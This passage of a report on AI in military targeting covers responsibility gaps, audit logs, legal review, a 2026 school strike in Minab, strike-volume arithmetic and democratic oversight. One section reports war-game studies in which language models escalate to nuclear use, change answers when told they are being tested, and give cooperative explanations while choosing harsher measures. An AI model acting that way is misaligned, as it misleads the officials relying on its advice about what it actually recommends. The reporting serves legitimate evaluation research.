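Some philosophers argue that with sufficiently independent machines the problem is deeper than proof, because nobody would deserve the blame. Andreas Matthias made the general argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied it to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). It can be set out in four steps:

1. People are responsible for a death only if they could foresee and control what caused it.
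2. A learning machine can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control.
3. The machine cannot bear the responsibility itself, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
4. So for some of the deaths it causes, nobody is responsible.

Sparrow argues that it is wrong to use weapons that choose their own targets, because a war is just only if someone can fairly answer for each death in it. In his view, the programmer may have been honest about the weapon's limits, and a commander who cannot control its choices should not be blamed for them.

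Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), reply with an analogy from engineering, where designers build to a tolerance. Suppose a regulator approves a weapon that misidentifies no more than one target in 1,000. If it fails more often, the maker is to blame. If a commander uses it in a city when it was approved for open sea, the commander is to blame for the result. If one in 1,000 was too lax, the regulator is to blame. Sometimes a civilian will die even though everyone did their job. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody is to blame then, as nobody is when a careful soldier makes an unavoidable mistake.

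Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), thinks the argument that no one is responsible for harm done by autonomous weapons is incoherent, because it assumes a machine that makes real decisions yet cannot answer for them. If the machine only carries out rules that people gave it, those people are responsible, however hard it is to divide the blame among hundreds of them. If it were a genuine agent, it would be responsible itself. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejects the claim that commanders lack control over such weapons. He argues that a commander who can release the weapon or hold it back controls whether the harm occurs, much as a commander does with human soldiers, even though nobody can predict everything they will do.

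Himmelreich's reply seems the most damaging, though it mostly shifts the blame rather than solving the problem. A commander can only choose whether to use such a weapon, so any blame has to be for taking an unreasonable risk. If testing was honest and the risk reasonable, nobody is at fault, as Simpson and Müller accept.

The lawyer Rebecca Crootof proposes that states pay for serious harm to civilians whether or not anyone has broken the law, under a system of "war torts", a term she introduced in 2016. Victims would not have to prove what a programmer or a commander knew, and an army whose software often made mistakes would see the cost in its budget. A rich state might treat the payments as the price of killing civilians, which is a fair worry if payment replaces prosecution, but states could have both. The greater obstacle is that states would have to agree to the system.

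Kevin Jon Heller, another legal scholar, doubts that machines widen the accountability gap. A soldier who sincerely mistakes a civilian car for a tank commits no crime, so the gap already exists in ordinary war, and weapons that made fewer mistakes would shrink it. Bo agrees that the gap exists but not that it is inevitable. Many so-called mistakes come from a series of failures in data, staffing and software, and the law could hold people responsible for those failures.

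### Blaming the person who signed

With decision support, a person always approves the strike, so someone formally has control. Investigators can find and question the officer who approved it, so Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, overstates the case for these systems when it argues that AI targeting breaks the old premise that someone must be available to question and hold to account. Investigators may still find no crime. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, includes "a human relying on an algorithm" in the responsibility gap because such a person may lack the guilty mind that the crime requires. This gap is in criminal law, and several people may still deserve moral blame.

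The opposite danger is that the approver gets too much blame. Madeleine Clare Elish found that people kept blaming pilots for accidents as automation took over flying. She called the human operator in such systems a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Bo reports the same tendency in cases about self-driving cars, and cites the idea of a "forced error", a human mistake that the rest of the system made inevitable.

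In a hypothetical case, a junior officer has 14 minutes for each file and approves a target whose label earlier reviewers have confirmed several times. The building is a school. The officer's name is on the approval, but other people set the number of targets, cut the staff who mapped civilians, and decided to use records that carried warnings. Most of them knew more about the risk than the officer and could have reduced it for every target on the list.

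A fairer rule would hold approvers responsible for what they could see and had time to examine, and commanders responsible for the time, staffing and thresholds they set. The US-led political declaration on military AI already sets a standard for commanders, who should "exercise appropriate care". *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* takes this to mean making conscious decisions about a particular use, informed by the system's function, its users' training and the target's surroundings. A general who approved Maven for all purposes and never asked how it treated old records would probably fail that standard.

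### Logs, versions and replay

Software could make responsibility easier to trace. A well-designed targeting system would record which data it used, which version of the model produced the recommendation, and what score and threshold applied. It would also record who opened the file, how long they looked at it, which warnings they dismissed, and who approved the strike. In earlier strikes, investigators had to reconstruct much of this from the memories of the people involved. With such a system, investigators could also rerun the same version on the same data, then change one thing, such as the date of a photograph, to see whether the recommendation changes.

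A log showing that a colonel dismissed an alert on 400 files with one click would be much better evidence of recklessness than three anonymous sources. Measured error rates would also help prove recklessness, because a commander who has received them cannot plead ignorance. This gives commanders a reason not to measure error rates. Scharf and Bazzy favour liability for knowingly contributing to a risky system, partly because ordinary fault-based rules reward people for not looking into how the system works.

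Scharf and Bazzy note that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a system behaved if it has changed since the strike. Maven contained Claude in February 2026 and other companies' models by the autumn, so anyone who wanted to replay the planning for the first day in Iran would need a model that the Pentagon has removed. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so the log has to contain the original answer. Even a perfect replay would show only what the model recommends, not necessarily why.

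Several suppliers may each hold part of the record, and their contracts may limit what they must hand over. Secrecy is the bigger limit, because the armed force under investigation usually controls both the logs and the decision to release them. Logs may also add to the unfairness junior staff face, because they record a lieutenant's click but not the phone call in which a superior asked why the target list was so short. If armed forces want logs to support fair judgments, they should record orders about pace and thresholds in the same system as approvals.

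### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by Article 36 but has reviewed its weapons for legality as a matter of policy since 1974.

It is disputed whether the legal review rule covers decision-support software. The ICRC does not count software that feeds a weapon system as an autonomous weapon if a human makes the decision. Binoculars and maps also help people choose targets, and nobody expects a legal review of each new map. Scharf and Bazzy argue that tools such as Lavender and the Gospel still need review, though they accept that no treaty obliges Israel to conduct one.

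The words "method of warfare" support their view, because they cover how an army fights as well as the weapons it uses. An army that decides to bomb people at home if they score above a certain number, after a 20-second check, has adopted a method of warfare, however the software is classified. A review of that method would have examined who counted as a militant in the training data, what the error rate was at each threshold, and whether the check could catch the most common mistakes. A review of the program alone would have missed most of these issues.

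Targeting software should also be reviewed again whenever someone replaces the model, lowers the threshold or applies it to a new population, because each of these changes the software, whereas a rifle stays the same after its review. Bo mentions a suggestion by the lawyer Paola Gaeta, which no court has tested, that people who seriously neglect an Article 36 review could themselves face criminal responsibility.

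### What followed the Minab strike

President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran for the school strike. On 5 March 2026 Reuters reported that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, and NPR later confirmed a similar preliminary finding, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). In May, Admiral Brad Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. On 24 June Trump still said, "I don't think it was us."

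*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that in July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked the Pentagon for an unclassified account within a week and a plan to prevent a repetition. The Pentagon answered that the investigation was continuing, although Central Command had held the findings since April. An official told CNN that layers of mistakes going back years had caused the further delay.

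The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays another reason, from one of CNN's sources, why the Pentagon had not ordered the usual full intelligence review. In 2025 a Defense Intelligence Agency review had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The White House and Pete Hegseth were angry, and the agency's director lost the post. If that account is right, the people who normally assess the effects of strikes had learned that they could lose their jobs over unwelcome findings.

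Congressional pressure grew in the autumn. On 8 October more than 70 Democratic members of Congress demanded an explanation from Hegseth, according to the Croatian outlet 24sata's *Pentagon nakon izbora sprema izviješće o napadu na školu u Iranu*. A week later Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay "disgraceful". Both chambers drafted clauses to force publication, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a committee within 30 days of completion, so the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon describes the investigation as continuing. In November Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, filed articles of impeachment against Hegseth, arguing that the secretary's dismantling of rules meant to limit civilian casualties had led to the strike,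 according to Iran's Mehr news agency.

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts that the Human Rights Council created in 2022, is the only official body to publish a legal conclusion. In September 2026 it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a strike on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd. Gulf News' *Report finds US attacks on Iranian school, sports complex* gives a combined toll of at least 178 civilians. The mission concluded that the school building in Minab was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base.

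The mission called the Minab strike indiscriminate, but it did not say that the United States had intentionally attacked a civilian object, presumably because the evidence suggests that planners took the school for a military building. It had made that finding against Israel in March over the 2025 bombing of Tehran's Evin prison, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Yet an indiscriminate attack is normally one that an attacker does not or cannot direct at a specific military target, and these missiles hit what planners had chosen. The mission's case seems to rest on recklessness, because it considers the failure to verify worse than negligence. Customary law arguably supports that, but Bo notes that the Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, and courts have had to treat such attacks as attacks directed at civilians. An American defence lawyer would argue mistake of fact and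 might well win.

No court is likely to hear the argument soon. The mission's findings don't bind anyone, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Neither Iran nor the United States belongs to the ICC. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for its own territory, but the mission's report also accuses Iranian officials of crimes against humanity, so Iran would be exposing its own leaders to prosecution.

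The mission interviewed 73 people. In June it asked the US government for information and meetings but received no reply. After the mission published its report, the White House said that only Iran had committed war crimes, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility because the United States had withdrawn from the council. Neither response, as reported, addressed how the school came to be on the target list. The administration has rejected the investigators rather than claim an honest mistake, which they could at least have checked, and its own account is still secret. By October it had announced no compensation for the families.

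### Earlier strikes without AI

Mistaken strikes went largely unpunished before Maven. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a building the Taliban had seized, but the coordinates led to an empty field, so the crew chose a nearby building that seemed to match the description. The charity had given US forces the hospital's location, but the crew did not have the no-strike list on board. The military's inquiry found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. General Joseph Votel said the strike was not a war crime because it was unintentional, but critics replied that recklessness can be enough to make a strike a war crime.

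In August 2021, analysts watched a white car in Kabul by drone for about eight hours and mistook an aid worker's errands for preparations for an attack. The air force's inspector general found no violation of the law in the strike that followed and attributed it partly to confirmation bias. The Pentagon punished no one. Scharf and Bazzy list Kabul among their examples of hidden error and blame overreliance on data. But people were interpreting the video, so the strike also shows that slow human observation can fail badly.

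| Strike | Deaths | What the US government made public | Penalties | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese embassy, Belgrade, 1999 | 3 | An explanation to China after about six weeks | CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six | $32.5 million in total |
| Hospital, Kunduz, 2015 | 42 | A redacted report after about seven months | Administrative penalties for 16 people | About $6,000 for each death |
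| Family home, Kabul, 2021 | 10 | An admission after 19 days and findings after about two months | None | Offered, amount not published |
| School, Minab, 2026 | At least 156 | No findings after almost nine months | None announced | None announced |

None of the four strikes led to a criminal trial, so AI did not create the failure to prosecute. Any penalties were administrative, and the CIA's fell hardest on a mid-level officer. The size of the payments depended more on the victims' diplomatic position than on the harm. Families in Kunduz received about a fortieth of the average amount per passenger that Iran obtained after taking its case to the International Court of Justice.

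Minab differs in how little the government has admitted. After the three earlier strikes, officials acknowledged within weeks that American forces had hit the wrong place, and published at least an outline of how it happened. The available evidence links the change to political decisions about secrecy, not to difficulty understanding the software. The Pentagon can release an inquiry from the same war. By early December the Army had given relatives of six soldiers killed by an Iranian drone in Kuwait a report of nearly 400 pages, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Officials had redacted much of it, so even American families learned only part of what happened, and the readable parts recommended no discipline.

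## How much force is used and how readily

International humanitarian law applies the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions to each attack separately. It sets no maximum number of attacks and does not require anyone to add up the civilian deaths expected from many lawful attacks. AI decision-support systems make this gap more important because they can increase the number of attacks while leaving each one as defensible as before.

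### Strikes multiplied by deaths per strike

A campaign's expected civilian death toll is the number of strikes multiplied by the average expected deaths per strike. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a week and each kills 4 civilians on average, for a weekly toll of 400. If new software halves the average to 2 deaths per strike but also lets the air force triple its strikes to 300, the weekly toll rises to 600.

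Whether better software saves lives overall depends on how much the number of strikes grows. If deaths per strike fall by 50 percent, total deaths rise once strikes more than double. A 25 percent increase in strikes cancels a 20 percent fall in deaths per strike, and a tenfold increase cancels a 90 percent fall.

Proportionality should slow this growth somewhat. Commanders normally attack the most valuable targets first, so later targets offer less military advantage and justify less civilian harm. If staff applied the rule strictly, more and more proposed strikes would fail it as a campaign went on. A fixed allowance of civilian deaths, like those Israeli officers described, doesn't shrink as targets become less valuable. The White House count of more than 13,000 targets in Iran, which Klare cites, includes 1,450 industrial targets. Bombing a weapons factory affects the fighting only once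 the enemy has used up its existing stocks.

The law on when states may go to war does take account of the total force used. Force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate to the attack that provoked it. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice considered the scale of the whole 1988 operation in which US forces destroyed two Iranian oil platforms. But this law binds governments, whose cases seldom reach a court, and it contains no rule that an officer reviewing the 700th target on a list could apply.

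### Three American campaigns

The United States has recently fought two air campaigns against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and one against Iran. Under President Biden, it fought Operation Poseidon Archer alongside Britain from January 2024 to January 2025. President Trump launched Operation Rough Rider in March 2025 and ended it in early May. The first phase of the Iran war ran from 28 February 2026 to a pause in early April.

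The Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, counted strikes and deaths in both Yemen campaigns. For Iran, the fullest count of civilian deaths comes from the Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), a US-based Iranian group, whose figures appear in KSL's *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll*. The table combines these figures with the US military's target counts.

| Campaign | Length | Volume | Civilians killed | Killed per day |
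|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon Archer, Yemen | 374 days | Fewer than 339 strikes | 21 | 0.06 |
| Rough Rider, Yemen | 53 days | 339 strikes, or more than 1,000 targets | 238 | 4.5 |
| Iran, to 7 April 2026 | 39 days | More than 13,000 US targets, plus Israel's | 1,701, by both countries' strikes | 44 |

The volume column mixes two units. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) explains that armed forces publish separate counts of targets, strikes and munitions, with no standard ratio between them. One strike can release several bombs, and several strikes can hit one target. In the first days of the Iran war, Israel hit roughly 2,000 targets in 2,500 strikes with 5,000 bombs. Deaths per target would therefore be about 2.5 times deaths per bomb, so the same campaign would look safer if measured by bombs.

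Counts of the bombing in Yemen differ by a factor of about three between sources. For Trump's Rough Rider campaign, the monitor counted 339 strikes, while official figures give more than 1,000 targets. For Biden's earlier campaign, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a report that counts 930 airstrikes from December 2023 onward, while the Yemen Data Project's database has fewer than 339. Comparing the larger number for Biden's campaign with the smaller one for Trump's would wrongly suggest that Biden bombed Yemen far more.

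The death counts vary too. Responsible Statecraft's *Pentagon says it killed at least 150 Yemeni civilians last year* (2026) reports that the Pentagon acknowledges 153 civilian deaths in Rough Rider. Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) reports that the Yemeni group Mwatana visited strike sites, interviewed 59 people and counted 208 deaths, with 5 in the operation before Rough Rider. Airwars gave 224 in 2025 and a minimum of 258 in 2026. The second figure may be a mistake, because Middle East Eye (2025) reports 258 as the Airwars total for all US actions in Yemen from 2002 until Rough Rider began.

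The Pentagon has published no total for civilian deaths in Iran. *Iran Says Nearly Half of Iranians Killed by US-Israeli Bombing Campaign Were Civilians* (2026) reports an Iranian official's count of 1,460. A joint brief by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, Airwars and HRANA's parent organisation gives at least 1,443 by 23 March. The rights group Hengaw, cited in ACLED's *Daily updates on the conflict unfolding in Iran and the wider region*, counted 595 in the first 21 days. None of these figures separates deaths caused by American strikes from those caused by Israeli ones.

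Even with these uncertainties, the two increases in civilian deaths clearly have different causes. Civilian deaths rose elevenfold between the Yemen campaigns, mostly because the average strike killed more civilians. At Rough Rider's rate of deaths per strike, Poseidon Archer's 21 deaths would have come from about 30 strikes, and every available count of its strikes is far higher.

Between Rough Rider and the Iran campaign, the number of US targets rose about thirteenfold while civilian deaths per target fell. Rough Rider killed about one civilian for every four targets. Even if American strikes caused all 1,701 civilian deaths in Iran, the rate there was one for every eight. On that assumption, total civilian deaths still rose sevenfold, in fewer days, which is the same pattern as in the invented example.

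The fall in deaths per target would not be real if HRANA had missed many of the dead. American strikes alone would have had to kill about 3,100 civilians to match the Rough Rider rate. The think tank CSIS estimates that Israel hit more than half of the targets in the first two weeks, so including Israel's targets would raise that number to more than 6,000. Central Command may also have divided Iranian bases into more separate targets than it did Houthi positions, which would lower the rate without reducing civilian deaths.

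### What else changed between the campaigns

The presence of AI alone can't explain the difference between the two Yemen campaigns, because US forces were already using it in the first. Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg in February 2024 that Maven had helped locate rocket launchers in Yemen.

The most visible change was in the political leadership. Pete Hegseth, the new defence secretary, favoured "maximum lethality" and complained of "stupid rules of engagement", according to Common Dreams. News Sniffer's *Trump promised peace but brings rapid increase in civilian casualties to Yemen*, an archived news article from the time of Rough Rider, concludes that commanders had relaxed earlier restraints on civilian casualties. Target choice also mattered. One attack on the fuel port at Ras Isa killed 84 people, more than a third of the campaign's civilian dead. US forces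 knew it was a port and said they meant to stop the Houthis receiving fuel there, so no classifier error was involved. Without that attack, Rough Rider would still have killed 154 civilians, seven times the toll of Poseidon Archer.

Several things besides AI help explain the pace of strikes in Iran. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising an investigation by The Economist, reports that the United States and Israel probably flew more offensive sorties on 28 February than the roughly 1,300 that American forces flew on the first day of serious fighting in 1991 or 2003. The opening strikes in 1991 hit about 150 targets, while the two allies hit more than 1,750 on their first day in Iran. Guided bombs, which let one aircraft hit several separate buildings, probably explain a good part of that difference. The same investigation describes the Pentagon's civilian-protection framework during the Iran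 campaign as the thinnest in a generation.

According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, the pace eased after the first day, probably because commanders were saving long-range missiles that cost around $3.5 million each. It rose again between the seventh and tenth days, when damage to Iran's air defences let aircraft fly closer and drop bombs that cost less than $100,000. It then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, because aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, and staff were probably running through the original targets faster than they could develop new ones.

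This suggests that the effect of AI on the number of strikes depends on what an air force runs short of. Suppose it can deliver 400 strikes a day but its staff can develop only 150 targets. Software that triples the staff's output raises strikes from 150 to 400 a day. If the staff could already develop 500 targets, the same software adds no strikes. In Gaza, according to +972 Magazine, the Israeli air force used to run out of targets, so producing them faster could lead to more bombing. In the first days of strikes on Iran, the United States worked from a target list it had built over years, and missiles and aircraft were probably the tighter limit. Maven could still have mattered by matching weapons to targets more quickly.

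No published study isolates the effect of AI on the number of strikes or civilian deaths. Airwars notes that air forces rarely declared more than 250 targets in a day before October 2023, and infers from the pace of targeting in Iran that AI was probably supplying US target lists. That may well be true, but researchers who infer the use of AI from the number of targets can't also use that number to show that AI raised it.

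### Whether precise war is easier to start

The number of strikes also depends on whether leaders fight at all and how long they continue. Critics of precision warfare argue that leaders hold back from war partly because they would lose soldiers, money and public support. If technology makes a war look accurate, lawful and likely to bring few such losses, leaders will be drawn to some wars they would otherwise have avoided and will find it easier to continue wars already under way. Most of the additional people killed will be in the countries under attack, and they have no vote in the attacking country.

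Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor at Yale, made the best-known version of this argument in *Humane* (2021). He writes that after 2001, American lawyers and activists concentrated on torture, detention and civilian casualties. They won real reforms, but he thinks these helped make an endless war acceptable, because public debate moved from whether to fight to how to fight. Moyn traces the worry back to Leo Tolstoy, who feared that gentler rules would make wars more common.

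Drones were the main example. In 2016 the US government said that it had carried out 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities from 2009 to 2015 and had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. Independent monitors counted several times as many civilian deaths. Even on the official figures, the campaign had no front line or end date and put almost no American lives at risk. Defenders of drone strikes, such as the philosopher Bradley Strawser in *Moral Predators* (2010), argued that if a strike is justified, a state has a duty not to risk its own soldiers unnecessarily.

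The critics' argument would also count against body armour and field hospitals, which reduce the losses of the side that has them. Few people want soldiers to die so that presidents will hesitate to use force. The argument is more persuasive as a reason for stricter political control over the use of precise weapons than as a reason to keep weapons imprecise.

Recent campaigns support this argument only in part. Rough Rider cost more than $1 billion by the end of April 2025, and Trump stopped it in early May because he was frustrated with the lack of progress, so a precise air campaign was still too expensive to continue indefinitely. The Iran war fits the argument better, because switching to cheaper bombs greatly reduced the daily cost and allowed what CSIS calls a "sustainable pace". But the war also killed 18 American service members, wounded more than 750, raised petrol prices and was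 unpopular, as KSL's September report notes. Trump resumed it anyway, although the critics expect public discontent to restrain a leader once a war harms the leader's own country.

Defenders of precision argue that it replaces heavier bombing and shortens wars. The first claim is correct for many wars that would happen anyway, because an air force that can hit a bunker with one guided bomb does not need to flatten the district around it. In Yemen, a crude comparison is with the 25,054 air raids that the Saudi-led coalition carried out between 2015 and 2022. But American precision didn't replace that bombing, which had stopped three years before Rough Rider began in March 2025. The realistic alternatives then were to escort merchant ships, negotiate or leave a lull in place, and each would probably have killed fewer civilians.

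The volume calculation can include the claim about length, since total strikes are the number per day multiplied by the number of days. If an air force triples its daily strikes and this ends the war in a third of the time, the total is unchanged, and any fall in deaths per strike reduces total deaths. If the war lasts two-thirds as long, the total number of strikes doubles, and halving the deaths per strike only keeps total deaths the same.

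The intense opening in Iran did not end the war. US forces struck for at least 12 nights in a row in July (Singh, 2026, *US military completes 12th straight night of strikes on Iran*). They struck again in September, when Iran said one night's strikes had killed 18 people, four of them at a wedding. On 4 December, Iran was still refusing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and the United States was still blockading Iranian ports (CBS News, *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*). Nobody can know how long a slower campaign would have taken, but the promise of a shorter war was one of the main reasons for accepting the pace of the first day, and after nine months it has not been fulfilled.

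AI could improve forecasts of civilian harm, but it also reduces the staff and time needed to prepare an attack, so a government can begin a campaign with less visible mobilisation. There is no public evidence that targeting software has persuaded any leader to start a war. Trump's stated reasons for attacking Iran concerned its nuclear programme, its armed allies and its government.

### Language models in simulated crises

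Language models could affect the decision to escalate more directly, by advising on it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes tools under development to help senior American officials plan for crises. For example, an officer might give a model data on Russian troop movements and ask for ways to deter an attack. Researchers have had models play war games to test what such advice might look like.

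Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2024, using five models that are now obsolete. In each game, one model played all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Every model escalated, sometimes suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. Peaceful actions were still more common, and nuclear ones were rare outliers, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback, performed worst.

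Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral version of the game with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed only how they used it. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. A short instruction to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut it by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature.

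The experiment had ten runs for each setting. It didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that conceded everything would have scored very well. If fewer than 50 words can halve escalation, a different 50 words can presumably increase it, so a staff that wants aggressive options could easily get them.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used much stronger models and a harder game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games across seven kinds of crisis. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The roughly 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a chosen action at random with a more extreme one.

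At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident mechanism raised an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the maximum. After one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

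GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had deadlines. Without a deadline, it was cautious and lost all four of its matches against other models. With one, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game and won six of eight matches. The sample is small, and only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the change. Still, an evaluator who tested only crises without deadlines would have judged the model safe.

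Payne's game also encouraged escalation. One of the two leaders had a risk-tolerant profile, some scenarios included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again", and a player could win outright by overwhelming the other. Human players given the same instructions might also have used nuclear weapons in the game, but the study had no human group for comparison.

Models are more restrained when researchers ask them for advice instead of running a contest. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 crisis and arms-control scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. Jensen and colleagues worry that planning tools that suggest nuclear threats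 this often could help make such threats normal.

The answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of the questions the model chose a nuclear option in only some of the runs. An officer who asks once could get a recommendation that the model would reverse if asked again. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. That may reflect real differences in doctrine, but planners who use a model to play the enemy would face a North Korea that readily chooses nuclear options, and might plan to strike it sooner.

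*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a stylised game far removed from a realistic crisis. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country whose leaders expected to win against an opponent that could not retaliate. Four of them, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least 83 percent of runs in every scenario and language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less often. When its side was already winning and had no need to launch, it launched in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese runs. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English rate to 93 percent, although the instruction concerned only the language of the analysis.

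All three of these studies included GPT-5.2, as did a fourth, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), which reused crisis exercises from American universities. The model's results varied greatly with the task.

| Study | Task | GPT-5.2's results |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leads a nuclear power against a nuclear rival over many turns | Tactical nuclear use in 64 percent of games |
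| Touchent | Advises a side expected to win, with no risk of retaliation | Launch in every English run |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommends one of five responses to a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers |
| Solopova and colleagues | Chooses economic, security and political measures in two rounds | Comparatively stable between rounds |

GPT-5.2, and language models in general, should therefore not be described as hawkish or cautious. Chupilkin's experiment, in which telling models that they were being tested changed their answers, supports this. For a military buyer, a useful test closely copies the planned use, including the system's standing instructions, its documents and any deadline, and repeats every question several times.

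Solopova and colleagues are among the few to compare models with people. They gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of students. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Both the models and the students chose more severe measures in the second round, so some of the escalation that researchers find in models may come from the structure of the games. The models' written explanations stressed cooperation, stability and reducing risk even as their choices became harsher. An official who read only the explanations could easily underestimate how severe the chosen measures were.

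Students are also a weak standard for judging advice on war. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive, but it tested much older models. All of these experiments measure only the advice, and its effect on a war depends on the person who reads it. Jensen and colleagues leave to future research whether such advice changes what people decide.

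## Democratic oversight of AI targeting

The law of war leaves governments to decide how readily they use force and how much they use. In a democracy, legislators, inspectors, judges and journalists are supposed to check those decisions. Companies that supply the software can also set conditions on its use. The United States is the most useful case because its government has openly set out to loosen these checks, and one supplier has fought the government in court.

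### What outsiders can see and stop

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Budget requests, reports that a law requires, and classified files if the Pentagon hands them over | Funding, senior appointments and, by passing a law, whole categories of use |
| Inspectors and auditors | Files and staff inside the department | Nothing directly, since they can only recommend |
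| Courts | Whatever the two sides file | Unlawful government acts, once someone with a right to sue does so |
| The press | Leaks, satellite images and strike sites | Nothing directly |
| Suppliers | Their contracts and their own tests, but seldom the user's questions or the strikes | Further sales and the next version |

Nobody listed in the table can stop a particular strike. They can affect the rules, staff and tools beforehand, or find out afterwards what happened. Both are harder to do with targeting software than with a missile.

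Targeting software is harder for outsiders to oversee than a new missile, which has its own line in the budget and a design that stays much the same for years. Outsiders can often identify a missile from fragments or video after an attack, but the rubble doesn't show which program put the building on a list or whether a reviewer dismissed a warning. Reporters knew within a week that American forces had probably hit the school in Minab, but nine months later nobody outside the government has established what Maven contributed.

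Software also changes faster than auditors can review it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a report on military AI on 14 October 2026, using staffing figures from February and progress figures from April. In between, the Pentagon had dropped the language model that Maven used on the first day of the Iran war. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that any policy on the technology would be out of date six months later.

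In some ways software should be easier to inspect. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, explains that a Claude model doesn't change once the military has installed it. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new one before approving it for operations. So for every version, Congress could ask to see a fixed model and its test results.

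The Pentagon also has a template for the record-keeping this would need. Under software rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, teams must record which AI models, versions and important datasets they used to write or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules cover AI that writes code, but a similar rule for AI that recommends targets would add little work, since the systems already track which version is running.

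### How the administration loosened its own limits

President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks". That September he told several hundred generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, that American forces would not fight with "stupid rules of engagement" and promised to "untie the hands" of the troops. A defence secretary can loosen rules of engagement considerably without asking Congress or breaking a treaty.

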